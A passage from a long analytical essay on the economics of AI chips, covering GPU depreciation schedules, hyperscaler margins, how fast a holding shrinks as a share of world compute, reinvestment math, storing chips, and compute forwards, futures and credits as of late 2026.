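Zeoli thinks hyperscalers' margins look too good, "but not because six years is too long". The cause is the age of the fleet. When purchases grow quickly, most chips are young and in their highest-earning years, but a straight-line schedule charges the same amount for those years as for later ones, when the chips earn less.

To see how large the effect is, suppose fleets differ only in how fast their purchases grow, and every chip follows Zeoli's example exactly and lasts six years. Margin here is profit as a share of net cash.

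| Yearly growth in purchases | Margin, straight-line | Margin, front-loaded |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 66% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 100% | 72% | 60% |

Tully cites a rise in AI capital spending from $250 billion in 2024 to $650 billion in 2026, which is growth of about 61% a year. At 60% growth, the straight-line method raises reported profit by about 15%. If purchases then stayed level, the margin would fall from 70% to 60% over five years, even if every chip earned as much as its owner expected.

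The understatement depends on rents falling as steeply as they did after 2023. An H100 put into service at the bottom of the market in October 2025 has probably earned more in its second year than in its first, so straight-line depreciation charged too much at the start. Chips bought during the shortage of 2026 look more like Zeoli's example, because their first-year rents are unusually high. The understatement is therefore probably growing again, just as rising rents make long schedules look safe.

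### Meta's fleet from the outside

Rajgopal estimated Meta's chip fleet and put his assumptions in a public spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have, and because its accounts are easier to read as it has no rental income. But this also makes its chips harder to value. A chip that ranks advertisements earns no rent, so its value in use depends on how much less Meta would earn without it.

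Meta's published totals allow a rough check of Burry's claim. At the end of 2025, Meta had $98.0 billion of servers and network equipment, at least 30% of it less than a year old. Depreciating all of it over five and a half years costs $17.8 billion a year, while depreciating it over three years would cost up to $32.7 billion a year. After tax, the difference is about a fifth of Meta's 2024 net income.

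That is close to Burry's 20.8%, but it requires a three-year life for every ordinary server and network switch as well as every GPU. If only half the pool were AI hardware, the effect would be about 10%. By 2028, AI hardware will probably be a larger part of the pool, and the pool may have grown faster than profit, so Burry's percentage is possible if his three-year life is right. Oracle's higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean its schedule is worse, because the same error takes a bigger share of profit at a company whose profit is small compared with its spending on chips.

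### Standing still, and earning a return

A correct depreciation charge can be a poor guide to maintenance spending, which is what a company must spend to keep its competitive position and sales volume. Rajgopal takes this idea from a 1986 letter by the investor Warren Buffett, who subtracted maintenance spending from profit and admitted that it can only be estimated.

According to Tully, Brightman thinks most hyperscaler spending is maintenance and only about a third pays for expansion. This is hard to believe if maintenance means keeping up the same amount of computing work. Replacing everything the companies bought in 2024, at its original price, would take only 38% of what they spend in 2026. The real cost would be lower because new chips do more work per dollar.

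Brightman's claim makes more sense if maintenance means keeping up with rivals, which is closer to Buffett's definition. A cloud company that has only maintained its 2024 capacity has fallen behind competitors that now have several times what they had then. Brightman compares the hyperscalers to supermarkets that must keep restocking their shelves, and thinks they are accepting losses on AI to protect older businesses such as search, office software and advertising.

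A chip can be a good investment even if its depreciation schedule understates the cost. At an interest rate of 10%, the first three years of income from Zeoli's H100 were worth $55,300 on the day of purchase, against a price of $40,000. The owner would have done well even if the chip had earned nothing after the third year, as Burry's theory implies, although a six-year schedule would then have been badly wrong.

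A depreciation schedule can also be correct when the purchase was a bad investment. Suppose a hypothetical chip costs $75,000, lasts six years and earns $15,000 a year. A six-year schedule is correct, and the company reports a profit of $2,500 every year. But at 10% interest, the income is worth only $65,300 on the day of purchase, so the owner would have been better off not buying the chip.

Kshirsagar cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain that AI companies' revenue in 2030 will fall $800 billion short of what they need to fund their spending. He raises the shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion by counting what he considers the full cost of ownership. The amount he adds depends on chips having short lives, but Bain's figure was large enough to worry investors without it.

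### What a loan implies about chip life

Loan terms offer a check on all these estimates because lenders lose money if a chip's value runs out before the loan ends, and gain nothing if the value lasts longer than expected. The two terms that matter most are the length of the loan and the advance rate, which is the share of the purchase price that the lender puts up.

Suppose a bank lends 70% of the price of a $40,000 H100, or $28,000, and the borrower repays it in equal parts over five years. After three years the borrower still owes $11,200, which the bank could lose if the chip is worthless by then. If the chip can be resold for $18,500, the sale would cover the debt. A five-year loan therefore suggests that the bank doubts Burry's three-year estimate, unless it is relying on something other than the chip. Banks often are, since a tenant with good credit may have signed a contract that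 covers the repayments. In that case, the loan is better evidence of the tenant's credit than of how long the chip will hold its value.

In late 2026, lenders reportedly lowered their advance rates, and some banks disagreed with Nvidia about how long chips last. A lower rate may mean that lenders expect shorter lives, but the shortage can also lower it by raising chip prices. If a chip's price rises by 58% and the bank keeps lending the same number of dollars, an advance rate of 70% drops to 44% even if the bank's view of the chip hasn't changed. Loan length is a better signal, because a bank that expected chips to last only three years would want to be repaid within that time.

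### What the 2026 evidence supports

Events in 2026 are evidence against AI chips generally lasting only two to three years. Google's cloud shut down its last machines with P100 chips in September, which Zeoli counts as nine years after the chip's launch. He also cites Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which kept 27,756 V100s more than 80% busy for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault too large for the chip to correct. In his annual letter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the life of its chips, servers and networking equipment at five to six years. CoreWeave has signed the A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

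By October, optimists were claiming that GPUs last much longer than six years. HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026) reports that, at a SpaceX results presentation, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said a GPU lasts at least eight years, and he and Elon Musk argued that GPUs no longer lose value with age. The article cited Silicon Data figures that put B200 resale prices at 158% of the original price. Both men had a financial interest in these claims, since Nvidia sells the chips and SpaceX was buying them with borrowed money.

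A chip can plausibly stay in service for eight years, but the claim that chips gain value describes conditions during a shortage. HardverFokusz.hu also reported that a gigawatt of AI capacity brings in $40 billion a year and pays for itself in less than a year. That revenue matches the rate on CoreWeave's shortest contracts. CoreWeave's five-year contracts earn between a quarter and a half as much, so an owner who wants a secure income would take two to four times as long to recover the cost.

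Burry's doubts apply better to chips bought at 2026 prices than to the older ones he was writing about. After three years on a six-year schedule, a $75,000 B200 has a book value of $37,500. To earn that back over the next three years, it must rent for an average of about $2.30 an hour, assuming that 80% of its hours are rented and running costs are $0.41 an hour. If its rent falls by 20% a year from the August 2026 price of $6.22 an hour, it will average about $2.60 over those three years. If the rent falls by 30% a year, it will average only about $1.55, and the owner will face a write-down. A buyer who paid 158% of the $75,000 price would need $3.33 an hour, which is more than the chip would earn in either case.

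## Measuring how fast a holding shrinks as a share of the world's compute

An owner's share of the world's compute can shrink even while their chips keep running and earning money, because other buyers add chips far faster than old ones wear out. The rate of decline depends mostly on how fast the world total grows. The most detailed public estimates of that growth come from Epoch AI's database of chip sales.

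### How fast new capacity is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You (2026) in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Chip designers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI infers them. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the methods, which vary by company. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch divides AI chip revenue by estimated average prices. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, and models what each chip costs to make. For Amazon, it works from the size of two data centres that serve Anthropic, and for Huawei, it combines other analysts' counts.

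In an earlier estimate from the same database, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1). The surge of 2023 falls within that period and probably explains most of the difference from the newer figure.

The count for any one type of chip could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error by the same factor every quarter doesn't affect the growth rate, but it still distorts a holder's share.

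### Sales and the installed total

A holder's share depends on all the chips installed worldwide, and that total can grow faster or slower than sales. The total and sales grow at the same rate only when sales have grown steadily for a long time. After a surge in sales, the installed total is small compared with new sales, so it grows faster than sales for a while.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 5.0 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of September 2024 and 16.5 million a year later. The total grew 3.3-fold, while quarterly sales grew 2.9-fold. The gap between the two growth rates has since narrowed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so 2.5-fold a year is a reasonable round figure for both the total and quarterly sales.

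These totals include chips that owners have already retired. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them in *AI Chip Sales* because it expects the effect to be small. Based on the quarterly figures, the total at the end of September 2025 would have been only about 6% lower if every chip had stopped working two years after its sale. Whether chips last three years or six therefore hardly affects the world total, although it matters a great deal to anyone who owns an old chip.

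The database also counts chips on delivery, before owners have installed them. If installation takes three months, the installed total is about a fifth smaller than the delivered total. It still grows at the same rate, as long as the delay doesn't change.

### Capacity to run agents

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to a chip's performance on some kinds of work. An AI agent builds up a long record of what it has read and done, and the chip needs quick access to that record. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations can fill a chip's fast memory, forcing the system to move data to slower storage and back.

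Epoch AI therefore built an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. By this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are much better at such work. At that rate, a holding of old chips that makes up 1% of this capacity falls to 0.22% in a year, though Li expects growth to slow.

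### The dilution formula

Suppose a holding H shrinks at a steady rate d through wear, while the world total W grows at a steady rate g. After t years

H = H₀ × e^(−dt) and W = W₀ × e^(gt)

Dividing one by the other gives the share s:

s = s₀ × e^(−(g + d)t)

The share falls at g plus d. These are continuous rates, so growth of 2.5-fold a year means g = ln 2.5, or 0.92. For whole years it is easier to use the yearly multiple G and the fraction of chips lost each year, δ:

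share after n years = s₀ × ((1 − δ) ÷ G)^n

The table applies this to a holder who starts with 1% of the world's compute and buys nothing more.

| Yearly growth of the total | Chips lost each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | None | 0.40% | 0.16% | 0.064% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8% | 0.40% | 0.16% | 0.062% |
| 2.5-fold | 9% | 0.36% | 0.13% | 0.048% |
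| 3.3-fold | None | 0.30% | 0.09% | 0.028% |

The replacement rates in repair records were 0.8% a year or less. At 0.8%, a year of wear reduces a holder's share of the world's compute as much as three days of growth in the world's total. Even at 9%, a figure many people get by misreading Meta's Llama 3 paper, a year of wear reduces it as much as five or six weeks of growth.

Very large holdings also shrink as a share of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI, the data centre Colossus 1 was the largest in the world in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. That was 2.0% of all the compute sold by the end of that month. Its owner had doubled it by February 2025, and its share was 2.1% at the end of March. By the end of September 2025, 200,000 H100-equivalents were 1.2% of the total.

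### The reinvestment condition

An owner can spend the rent from old chips on new ones. Let c be the cash that one H100-equivalent earns in a year after running costs, and q the price of adding one more. If the owner spends the cash as it comes in, the holding grows at c ÷ q, minus wear. To keep its share it must grow at least as fast as the world total:

c ÷ q ≥ g + d

With g at 0.92 and d at 0.01, the holding must earn about 92% of the price of new capacity every year, so a new system has to pay for itself in about 13 months. An owner who saves the rent and buys only at the end of each year must earn about 150%.

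An H100 rented out at the October 2026 rate of $2.74 an hour brings in about $16,000 a year after running costs. The result depends on how much of the cost of new capacity the owner has to pay.

| What the owner buys | Price per H100-equivalent | Yearly return | Keeps its share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 chips alone, at $37,000 each | $14,600 | 110% | Yes |
| B200s in complete systems, at $75,000 each | $29,700 | 54% | No |
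| A whole data centre | $50,000 | 32% | No |

The chip price comes from Epoch AI, which also counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. This price excludes the server, so it applies only to someone who already has powered machines without chips. Cao and colleagues derived the system price from a list price. The last row is based on Amazon's New Carlisle site, which houses chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost $35 billion.

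An owner who already has spare space and power therefore falls well short. At that system price, an H100 would have to rent for about $4.36 an hour to close the gap.

Owning B200s instead makes little difference. At the posted rent of $6.22 an hour in August 2026, a B200 earned about $40,000 a year, or 53% of the price of a new system. At the implied rent of $9.52 in late November, it would earn 84% of that price. But the shortage that raised rents also raised chip prices. If the buyer has to pay 158% of the original price, as Silicon Data's resale figures suggest, the return falls back to 53%.

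Reinvestment still slows the loss. With a steady return of 54%, the 1% share of an owner who spends every dollar earned on new systems would fall to about 0.3% after three years, compared with 0.06% for an owner who buys nothing. The 0.3% figure ignores taxes and the months it takes to install the new systems.

HardverFokusz.hu reports that AI capacity pays for itself in less than a year, but only the best-paid short contracts earn that much. If the average owner did too, rent alone would be enough to keep a holding's share of the world's compute from shrinking.

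### Why cheaper compute doesn't help

New chips deliver more for the money every year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance the average dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, or 45% without adjusting for it. The gains come in bursts. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Over a longer period and across chip generations, it has doubled about every 2.5 years, a rate of 32% a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

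It might seem that an owner could keep up by waiting for these gains, but rivals' money goes further too. Write p for the rate at which compute gets cheaper and m for the growth of the world's spending on it. Then the total grows at

g = m + p

In a market with plenty of competition, rents just cover an owner's interest i, the fall in the price of new compute, and wear:

c ÷ q = i + p + d

Putting both into the reinvestment condition, p and d cancel, which leaves

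i ≥ m

However quickly chips improve, an owner who earns an ordinary return keeps their share of the world's compute only if that return at least matches the growth in world spending on chips. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on the chips themselves rose 63%, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, and few investments return that much in a year.

Current returns include some profit from the shortage. Of the 54% that an H100's rent earns on new systems, about 37 points make up for the usual fall in the price of compute and one point covers wear. The other 16 points would be a good return in most industries.

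A company that designs its own chips has an advantage because it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. If Google paid the same as other companies for the rest of the system and earned the same rent, its return would be about 82%, which is still a little too low.

### Outside money

Keeping a constant share therefore takes money from outside the holding. An owner of 1,000 H100s would need to add about 1,500 H100-equivalents in the first year, which would cost $45 million. The old and new chips would earn about $26 million during the year, leaving a shortfall of $19 million. If rents and prices stayed constant, the shortfall would grow 2.5-fold every year, along with the holding.

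The companies that have gained share pay for it with money from their other businesses or from investors. The five largest hyperscalers raised their combined share by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five companies' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, including cash from advertising and office software.

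AI developers have expanded their computing power even faster, mostly by renting it. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, counting improvements in hardware. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

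### Higher rent, smaller share

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by 38%. If world compute grew 2.5-fold a year, an H100's share of it would have fallen by about 32% over the same five months. An owner could therefore have earned more by renting out the chip on a new contract while still falling behind rivals.

Strong demand caused both changes. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. This raises the rent on existing chips and also gives buyers a reason to order more, which further reduces the existing chips' share of the world's compute once the new ones arrive.

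Meanwhile, the H100 could do more useful work than before. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model that reaches a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that drop comes from better models and software, but everyone can use those, so they don't restore the owner's share of the world's compute.

### Is share the right measure?

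A holder's influence need not match its share of the world's compute, which is only one of the resources in Christiano's argument. A laboratory with a small share can have more influence than an advertising company with a large one, because much of the world's compute goes to work that has little to do with the most capable models. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI developers don't use most of it, and other likely uses include recommender systems and smaller developers' models.

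This objection can also make dilution look worse. A holder who wants to keep up with the leading developers should compare its compute with theirs, which has grown faster than the world total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a cluster just large enough for today's biggest training run would supply about 1.5% of the compute required for the biggest run three years later.

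Growth may also slow. Epoch AI sees some sign of a slowdown since 2024. It isn't statistically significant, and it may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin chips by July 2026. But Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, measured in compute, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which suggests faster growth.

Money will probably limit growth in the longer run. Bain expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as $1.5 trillion by 2031, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). Bloomberg estimated AI capital spending at $650 billion in 2026, which implies growth of about 18% a year, though the two figures may not cover quite the same things. If compute per dollar keeps improving by 45% a year, new capacity would grow about 1.7-fold a year. A 1% share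 of the world's compute, with nothing added to it, would then fall to 0.2% after three years. If spending didn't grow, the share would still fall to about 0.33%.

If the world's compute grows 1.7-fold a year, a holding needs a return of 54% to keep a constant share without outside money. Whether owners would still earn that much depends on why growth had slowed. If power or memory ran short, rents would stay high and owners could reinvest enough to keep their share. If tenants stopped paying for more compute, rents would fall along with growth. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 an hour, new systems return only about 30%, so the holding would lose share whenever the world's total grew faster than about 1.3-fold a year.

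A further objection is that a holder may need a large share only during a decisive period. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a "narrow window" to pull ahead. If they are right about the window, a holder's share ten years from now may not matter.

The relevant measure would be the holder's share of the computation done during the decisive period. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a holder who has 1% today and buys nothing more would do 0.6% of the world's AI computation over the next year. If the decisive period is a year that starts three years from now, the same chips would do only 0.04% of that year's computation. Dilution is therefore a minor problem for someone who expects the decisive period to start at once, but a serious one for someone who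 expects it in the 2030s or doesn't know when it will come.

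## Storing chips or buying claims on future computing time

Someone who expects to need compute in three or ten years, and not before, could buy chips now and store them unused, sign a contract for GPU-hours to be delivered later, or hold a credit that a provider promises to honour. These options differ in what they preserve and in who bears the loss if something goes wrong.

### Chips in a warehouse

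A chip stored somewhere dry, cool and free of static electricity should still work years later. The parts around it age sooner. Thermal paste dries out, small batteries run flat, and flash drives can lose data after a long time without power. The warranty usually starts at delivery, and much of it expires while the chip is in storage. Software support also ends eventually, as it already has for the V100.

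Storing a chip to prevent wear saves little money, because chips wear little in use. For a $40,000 H100, avoiding a 0.8% yearly risk of failure is worth $320 a year.

The rent forgone is much larger. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of ways to power AI data centres in the United States, values idle chips as

value lost = idle hours × number of chips × spot rent per GPU-hour

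At the study's H100 rent of $2.40 an hour, storing a chip for a year forgoes about $21,000 in rent. This assumes that a tenant would have paid for every hour, and it leaves out the running costs that an idle chip avoids. If tenants would have rented 80% of the hours and the chip costs $0.36 an hour to run, the loss is about $13,700. That is still more than forty times what storage saves, so an owner who has power is better off running the chips until they are needed.

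Some owners have to store chips because they lack powered buildings to put them in. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in late 2025 that the company had chips in inventory it couldn't plug in for this reason. An owner in this position gives up no rent, since the chips couldn't have earned any, but still loses the interest on the purchase price and the value the chips lose while they wait. For a B200 bought at $75,000, with annual interest of 10% and a 20% annual loss of value, waiting six months costs about $11,000.

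The study uses a rent of $2.40 an hour to estimate how much an owner should pay to get power sooner. An H100 uses about $0.11 of electricity an hour, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so an hour's delay costs as much as 21 hours of electricity. Paying double for power from temporary generators can therefore be sensible. For AI laboratories, the study treats $2.40 as a lower bound, because a laboratory that got less value than that from an hour could rent it to someone else.

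### Stocks built up before export controls

The best reason to buy chips early is that nobody may be willing or allowed to sell them later. High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm that founded DeepSeek, had acquired about 10,000 A100s before the United States first restricted their sale to China in October 2022. It ran them in its own cluster, so it got years of use from them as well as protection against the controls. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company's existing stock of high-end chips was enough to train several more generations of models.

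Export controls can also ruin the value of stockpiled chips that still work, if the intended buyers are in another country. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments because the intended buyers could no longer get the chips.

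A buyer outside China faces a milder version of the same risk, since a severe shortage can also make chips hard to get. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that H100 prices rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage. Anyone with an H100 in storage could have sold it at a profit, but only before the shortage eased.

### The alternative of buying later

Suppose an investor has $30 million, enough for 1,000 H100-equivalents in complete systems at about $30,000 each. The investor could buy the systems now and store them for three years, or put the money in the bank at 4% and buy then. If compute per dollar improves by 32% a year, the long-run rate, the money will then buy about 2,600 H100-equivalents. At the recent rate of 45%, it will buy about 3,400.

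The investor's share of the world's compute shrinks whether they store chips or buy them later. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, stored chips keep 6% of their original share after three years, and chips bought later start with 17% to 22% of that original share. Running the chips from the first day and reinvesting the rent would have kept about 30%.

Used prices show the same pattern over a longer period. At the prices in *DumpsterCluster*, the launch price of one A100 would have bought six used A100s by March 2026, and the launch price of one V100 would have bought more than 160 used V100s. Storing chips beats keeping money in the bank only if the price of compute rises faster than the money earns interest. That has happened in two shortages in four years, but an owner who rented the chips out would have had the same gain plus the rent.

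### Contracts for future GPU-hours

A buyer who contracts for computing time doesn't need a warehouse or a data center. OpenAI's first contract with CoreWeave, signed in March 2025 and worth up to $11.9 billion, runs for about five years. But an ordinary five-year contract is a poor way to save compute for later, because the hours start as soon as the machines are ready and any the buyer doesn't use are lost. Someone who wants computing time in 2030 needs a contract that starts in 2030, and few suppliers will quote a price that far ahead.

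Buyers mostly secure future computing time by reserving data centres that don't exist yet. The consulting firm BCG reports that customers have committed to about 92% of new capacity before it is built. Some pay for far more than they use, and a few corporate GPU clusters are busy only 5% of the time. BCG thinks this can still be rational, because a company with too little compute may be unable to train its next model. But this insurance is expensive, because a tenant with spare hours can often sell them only to the original supplier.

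Most long contracts fix the price as well as the quantity. A customer who signed at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 was paying about a dollar less than the market rate a year later. A customer who signs at the peak of a shortage pays more than the market rate once prices fall. BCG suggests copying oil contracts, which often fix the volume and let the price follow an index. Such a contract would guarantee access to the machines, but the customer's rent would still rise and fall with the market.

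The supplier may also fail. Suppose a tenant reserves 1,000 H100s for five years at $2.00 an hour and pays a quarter of the $87.6 million in advance. The supplier goes bankrupt after one year, with $17.5 million of the prepayment unused. If creditors recover 35%, the tenant loses $11.4 million. Renting replacements at $2.74 an hour would cost $26 million more than the original rate over the remaining four years, so a rise in rents can cost the tenant more than the lost prepayment.

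A supplier is more likely to fail when rents are low, because a glut of capacity cuts its income. The same glut makes it cheaper for the tenant to find replacement machines, which reduces the tenant's loss. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) builds this link between rents and supplier failure into a pricing model.

The same paper infers suppliers' risk of failure from the interest they pay on their debt. It puts the yearly risk at about 7% for CoreWeave and 0.5% for the parent companies of the hyperscalers. If those rates held, CoreWeave would have a 70% chance of surviving five years and a 25% chance of surviving twenty. A hyperscaler would have a 90% chance of surviving twenty. The true risks are probably lower, because lenders also charge for uncertainty, but the safety of a claim that has to last for decades still depends heavily on who issued it.

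Lesser failures, such as outages, are more common. Suppliers typically give refunds or credits rather than the missing hours, which is little help to a buyer who needed the computing time that week. Amazon's credits are 10% to 25% of the monthly fee, according to the paper.

### Why today's rent can't fix a future rent

For something that can be stored, today's price limits the price of future delivery. Suppose oil costs $80 a barrel, storage costs $4 a year and the interest rate is 5%. If someone offers $95 for oil in a year's time, a trader can buy a barrel now, store it, deliver it and make $7 without risk. Traders keep doing this until the forward price is close to $88. In general

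F = S × e^((r + c − y)T)

where F is the forward price, S is today's price, r is the interest rate, c is the cost of storage as a yearly rate, and T is the time in years. The last term, y, is the convenience yield, which is the benefit of having the goods at hand in case they run short.

Nobody can do this with electricity, or with GPU-hours. A trader who is offered $4.00 for an hour in 2028 can't buy one for $2.74 today and keep it. The forward price instead depends on what people expect:

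F = expected future rent + risk premium

The premium is positive if worried tenants are more eager than landlords to fix the price, and negative if landlords and their lenders are more eager.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, treats electricity as a precedent for compute. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) quotes the agency's earlier description of electricity as something customers have to use as they need it, and asks whether compute can be stored.

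*On the spot-futures no-arbitrage relations in commodity markets* (2015) cites evidence that electricity futures predict later spot prices rather poorly, though German day-ahead contracts do better. The paper also proves that futures prices converge on the spot price by the delivery date, whether or not the commodity can be stored. Futures prices are therefore least reliable as forecasts when delivery is far off, and someone saving compute would need those long-range forecasts.

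The lack of storage also makes these contracts riskier to sell. A dealer who promises to deliver oil later can buy it today and store it. *Variance Optimal Hedging for continuous time processes with independent increments and applications* (2009) explains that a dealer in electricity can't use the spot market this way and must hedge with other forward contracts. Dealers in compute have hardly any forward contracts to hedge with yet.

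Chips can be stored for later use, which puts a loose ceiling on forward rents, the prices agreed now for future computing time. Buying a B200 for $75,000 and holding it for two years at 10% interest costs about $90,800. An owner who then rents it out 80% of the time for three years needs about $4.80 an hour to recover that and the running costs. A tenant with powered space could buy and store a chip instead, so they would have no reason to agree now to pay much more than this for those years. Forward rents have no similar floor, because nobody can save today's surplus computing hours for 2028.

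The *Defaultable-Commodity Framework* shows how much a forward price depends on its assumptions, using the example of an H100 hour bought in late 2024 for delivery two years later.

1. The starting rent is $2.58. The model assumes a decline of 25% a year, which gives $1.57.
2. There is a 16% chance that the H100 will by then have dropped into a cheaper class of old chips. Including this lowers the price to $1.49.
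3. The supplier has an 87% chance of surviving until delivery, which makes the promise worth $1.30.
4. Expected recoveries after a bankruptcy add $0.12 and expected outages subtract $0.04, so the final price is about $1.37.

On the delivery date, neocloud customers were paying $2.74. Neoclouds charge more than the part of the market the model prices, but not twice as much. The model's careful credit adjustments change the price by about 8%, but its rent forecast was off by much more. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* does better with the A100. It predicts a rent of $1.53 for early 2026, based on a rent of $3.00 three years earlier, and the actual rent was $1.62. The model accounts for obsolescence but not demand, so it works when demand is steady.

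### Compute futures in December 2026

A futures contract is a standardized forward contract that trades on an exchange. Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* (2026) compares compute futures with the oil futures that airlines buy to control their fuel costs. Several exchanges have announced plans for compute futures.

| Exchange | Index | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
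| CME Group | Silicon Data, H100 and B200 | Planned for 5 October, then delayed by the CFTC's review |
| Intercontinental Exchange | Ornn's Compute Price Index | Announced in May |
| Nodal Exchange | Compute Desk, Hopper and Blackwell chips | Seeking approval in November |
| Architect | Compute Desk | Seeking approval in November |

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set the October date, subject to review. Campbell, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that approval would not come in time. The CFTC then extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues", according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). On 18 November, Srinivasan (2026), in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, reported that Nodal and Architect were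 still waiting. GARP (2026), a risk managers' association, covered the Intercontinental Exchange plan. By early December, there were no reports that any of the four had opened for trading in the United States, so there was no volume to measure.

CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, has complained about the delay. He pointed out that Kalshi, a market for bets on future events, already offered a similar product, according to an August report, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026).

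CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* says the planned contracts will each cover 730 GPU-hours, about a month of one chip's time, with delivery months up to three years ahead. The contracts settle in cash. Suppose a laboratory buys 100 H100 contracts for a month in 2028 at $2.50 an hour, which covers 73,000 GPU-hours. If the index rises to $3.50, the laboratory receives $73,000, enough to pay the extra rent on those hours. If the index falls to $1.50, the laboratory pays $73,000 but can rent more cheaply. Either way, its cost is fixed at about $2.50 an hour, but it still has to find the machines. In a month like September 2026, when GPU supply had run out, it might have the money but find no GPUs to rent.

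The hedge is also inexact because the performance of rented GPUs of the same type can vary by up to 38%, according to Silicon Data research reported by Transformer. Companies that rent out GPUs set some of the posted prices that go into the indexes, and the CFTC worries that they could move a settlement by changing those prices. The large ones may not want better indexes. Semafor quotes Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, as saying that hyperscalers benefit from opaque pricing.

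*AI Token Futures Market* points out a further problem with futures on the chips themselves: new generations arrive every 18 to 24 months, so a chip promised a year ahead may be obsolete by delivery. An earlier attempt to trade computing power, the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, closed in 2016 after its founders struggled to standardise even ordinary processors.

### A compute credit from 1995

A credit is a simpler promise, which the holder can redeem at any time. Its value depends almost entirely on the unit it is denominated in, and the choice of unit matters more the longer the holder waits to redeem it.

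Suppose a provider has always owned the world's fastest supercomputer, and in 1995 it charged $3,000 (an invented price) for an hour on the whole machine. The fastest machine that year was Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, which ran at 170 billion operations a second. A customer could have spent the $3,000 on any one of three credits and redeemed it in late 2026, at $2.74 per H100-hour. An H100 is rated at about 34 trillion operations a second at the high precision supercomputers use. The provider's largest machine is now El Capitan, which led the world ranking in November 2025 at 1.8 billion billion operations a second.

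| What the credit fixed in 1995 | What it buys now | Calculation, compared with 1995 | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 1,100 H100-hours | 220,000 times as much | $3,000 |
| 612 trillion operations | 18 seconds on one H100 | The same | About 1 cent |
| One hour of the provider's whole capacity | One hour of El Capitan | 10.6 million times as much | About $145,000 |

The credit for a fixed quantity of computing time provided exactly the time promised but lost nearly all its value. The same would happen today to a credit fixed in H100-hours or in *standardized compute units*. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) defines one such unit as an H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for an hour. This kind of credit suits hardly anyone except people who know exactly which calculation they will need to run.

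The dollar credit came to buy much more compute because compute prices fell so far. It was still a poor way to save, since it paid no interest and US consumer prices have more than doubled since 1995. The same $3,000 kept in a bank could have bought more compute. A dollar credit is worth having only if the provider adds a discount or gives credit holders priority when machines are scarce.

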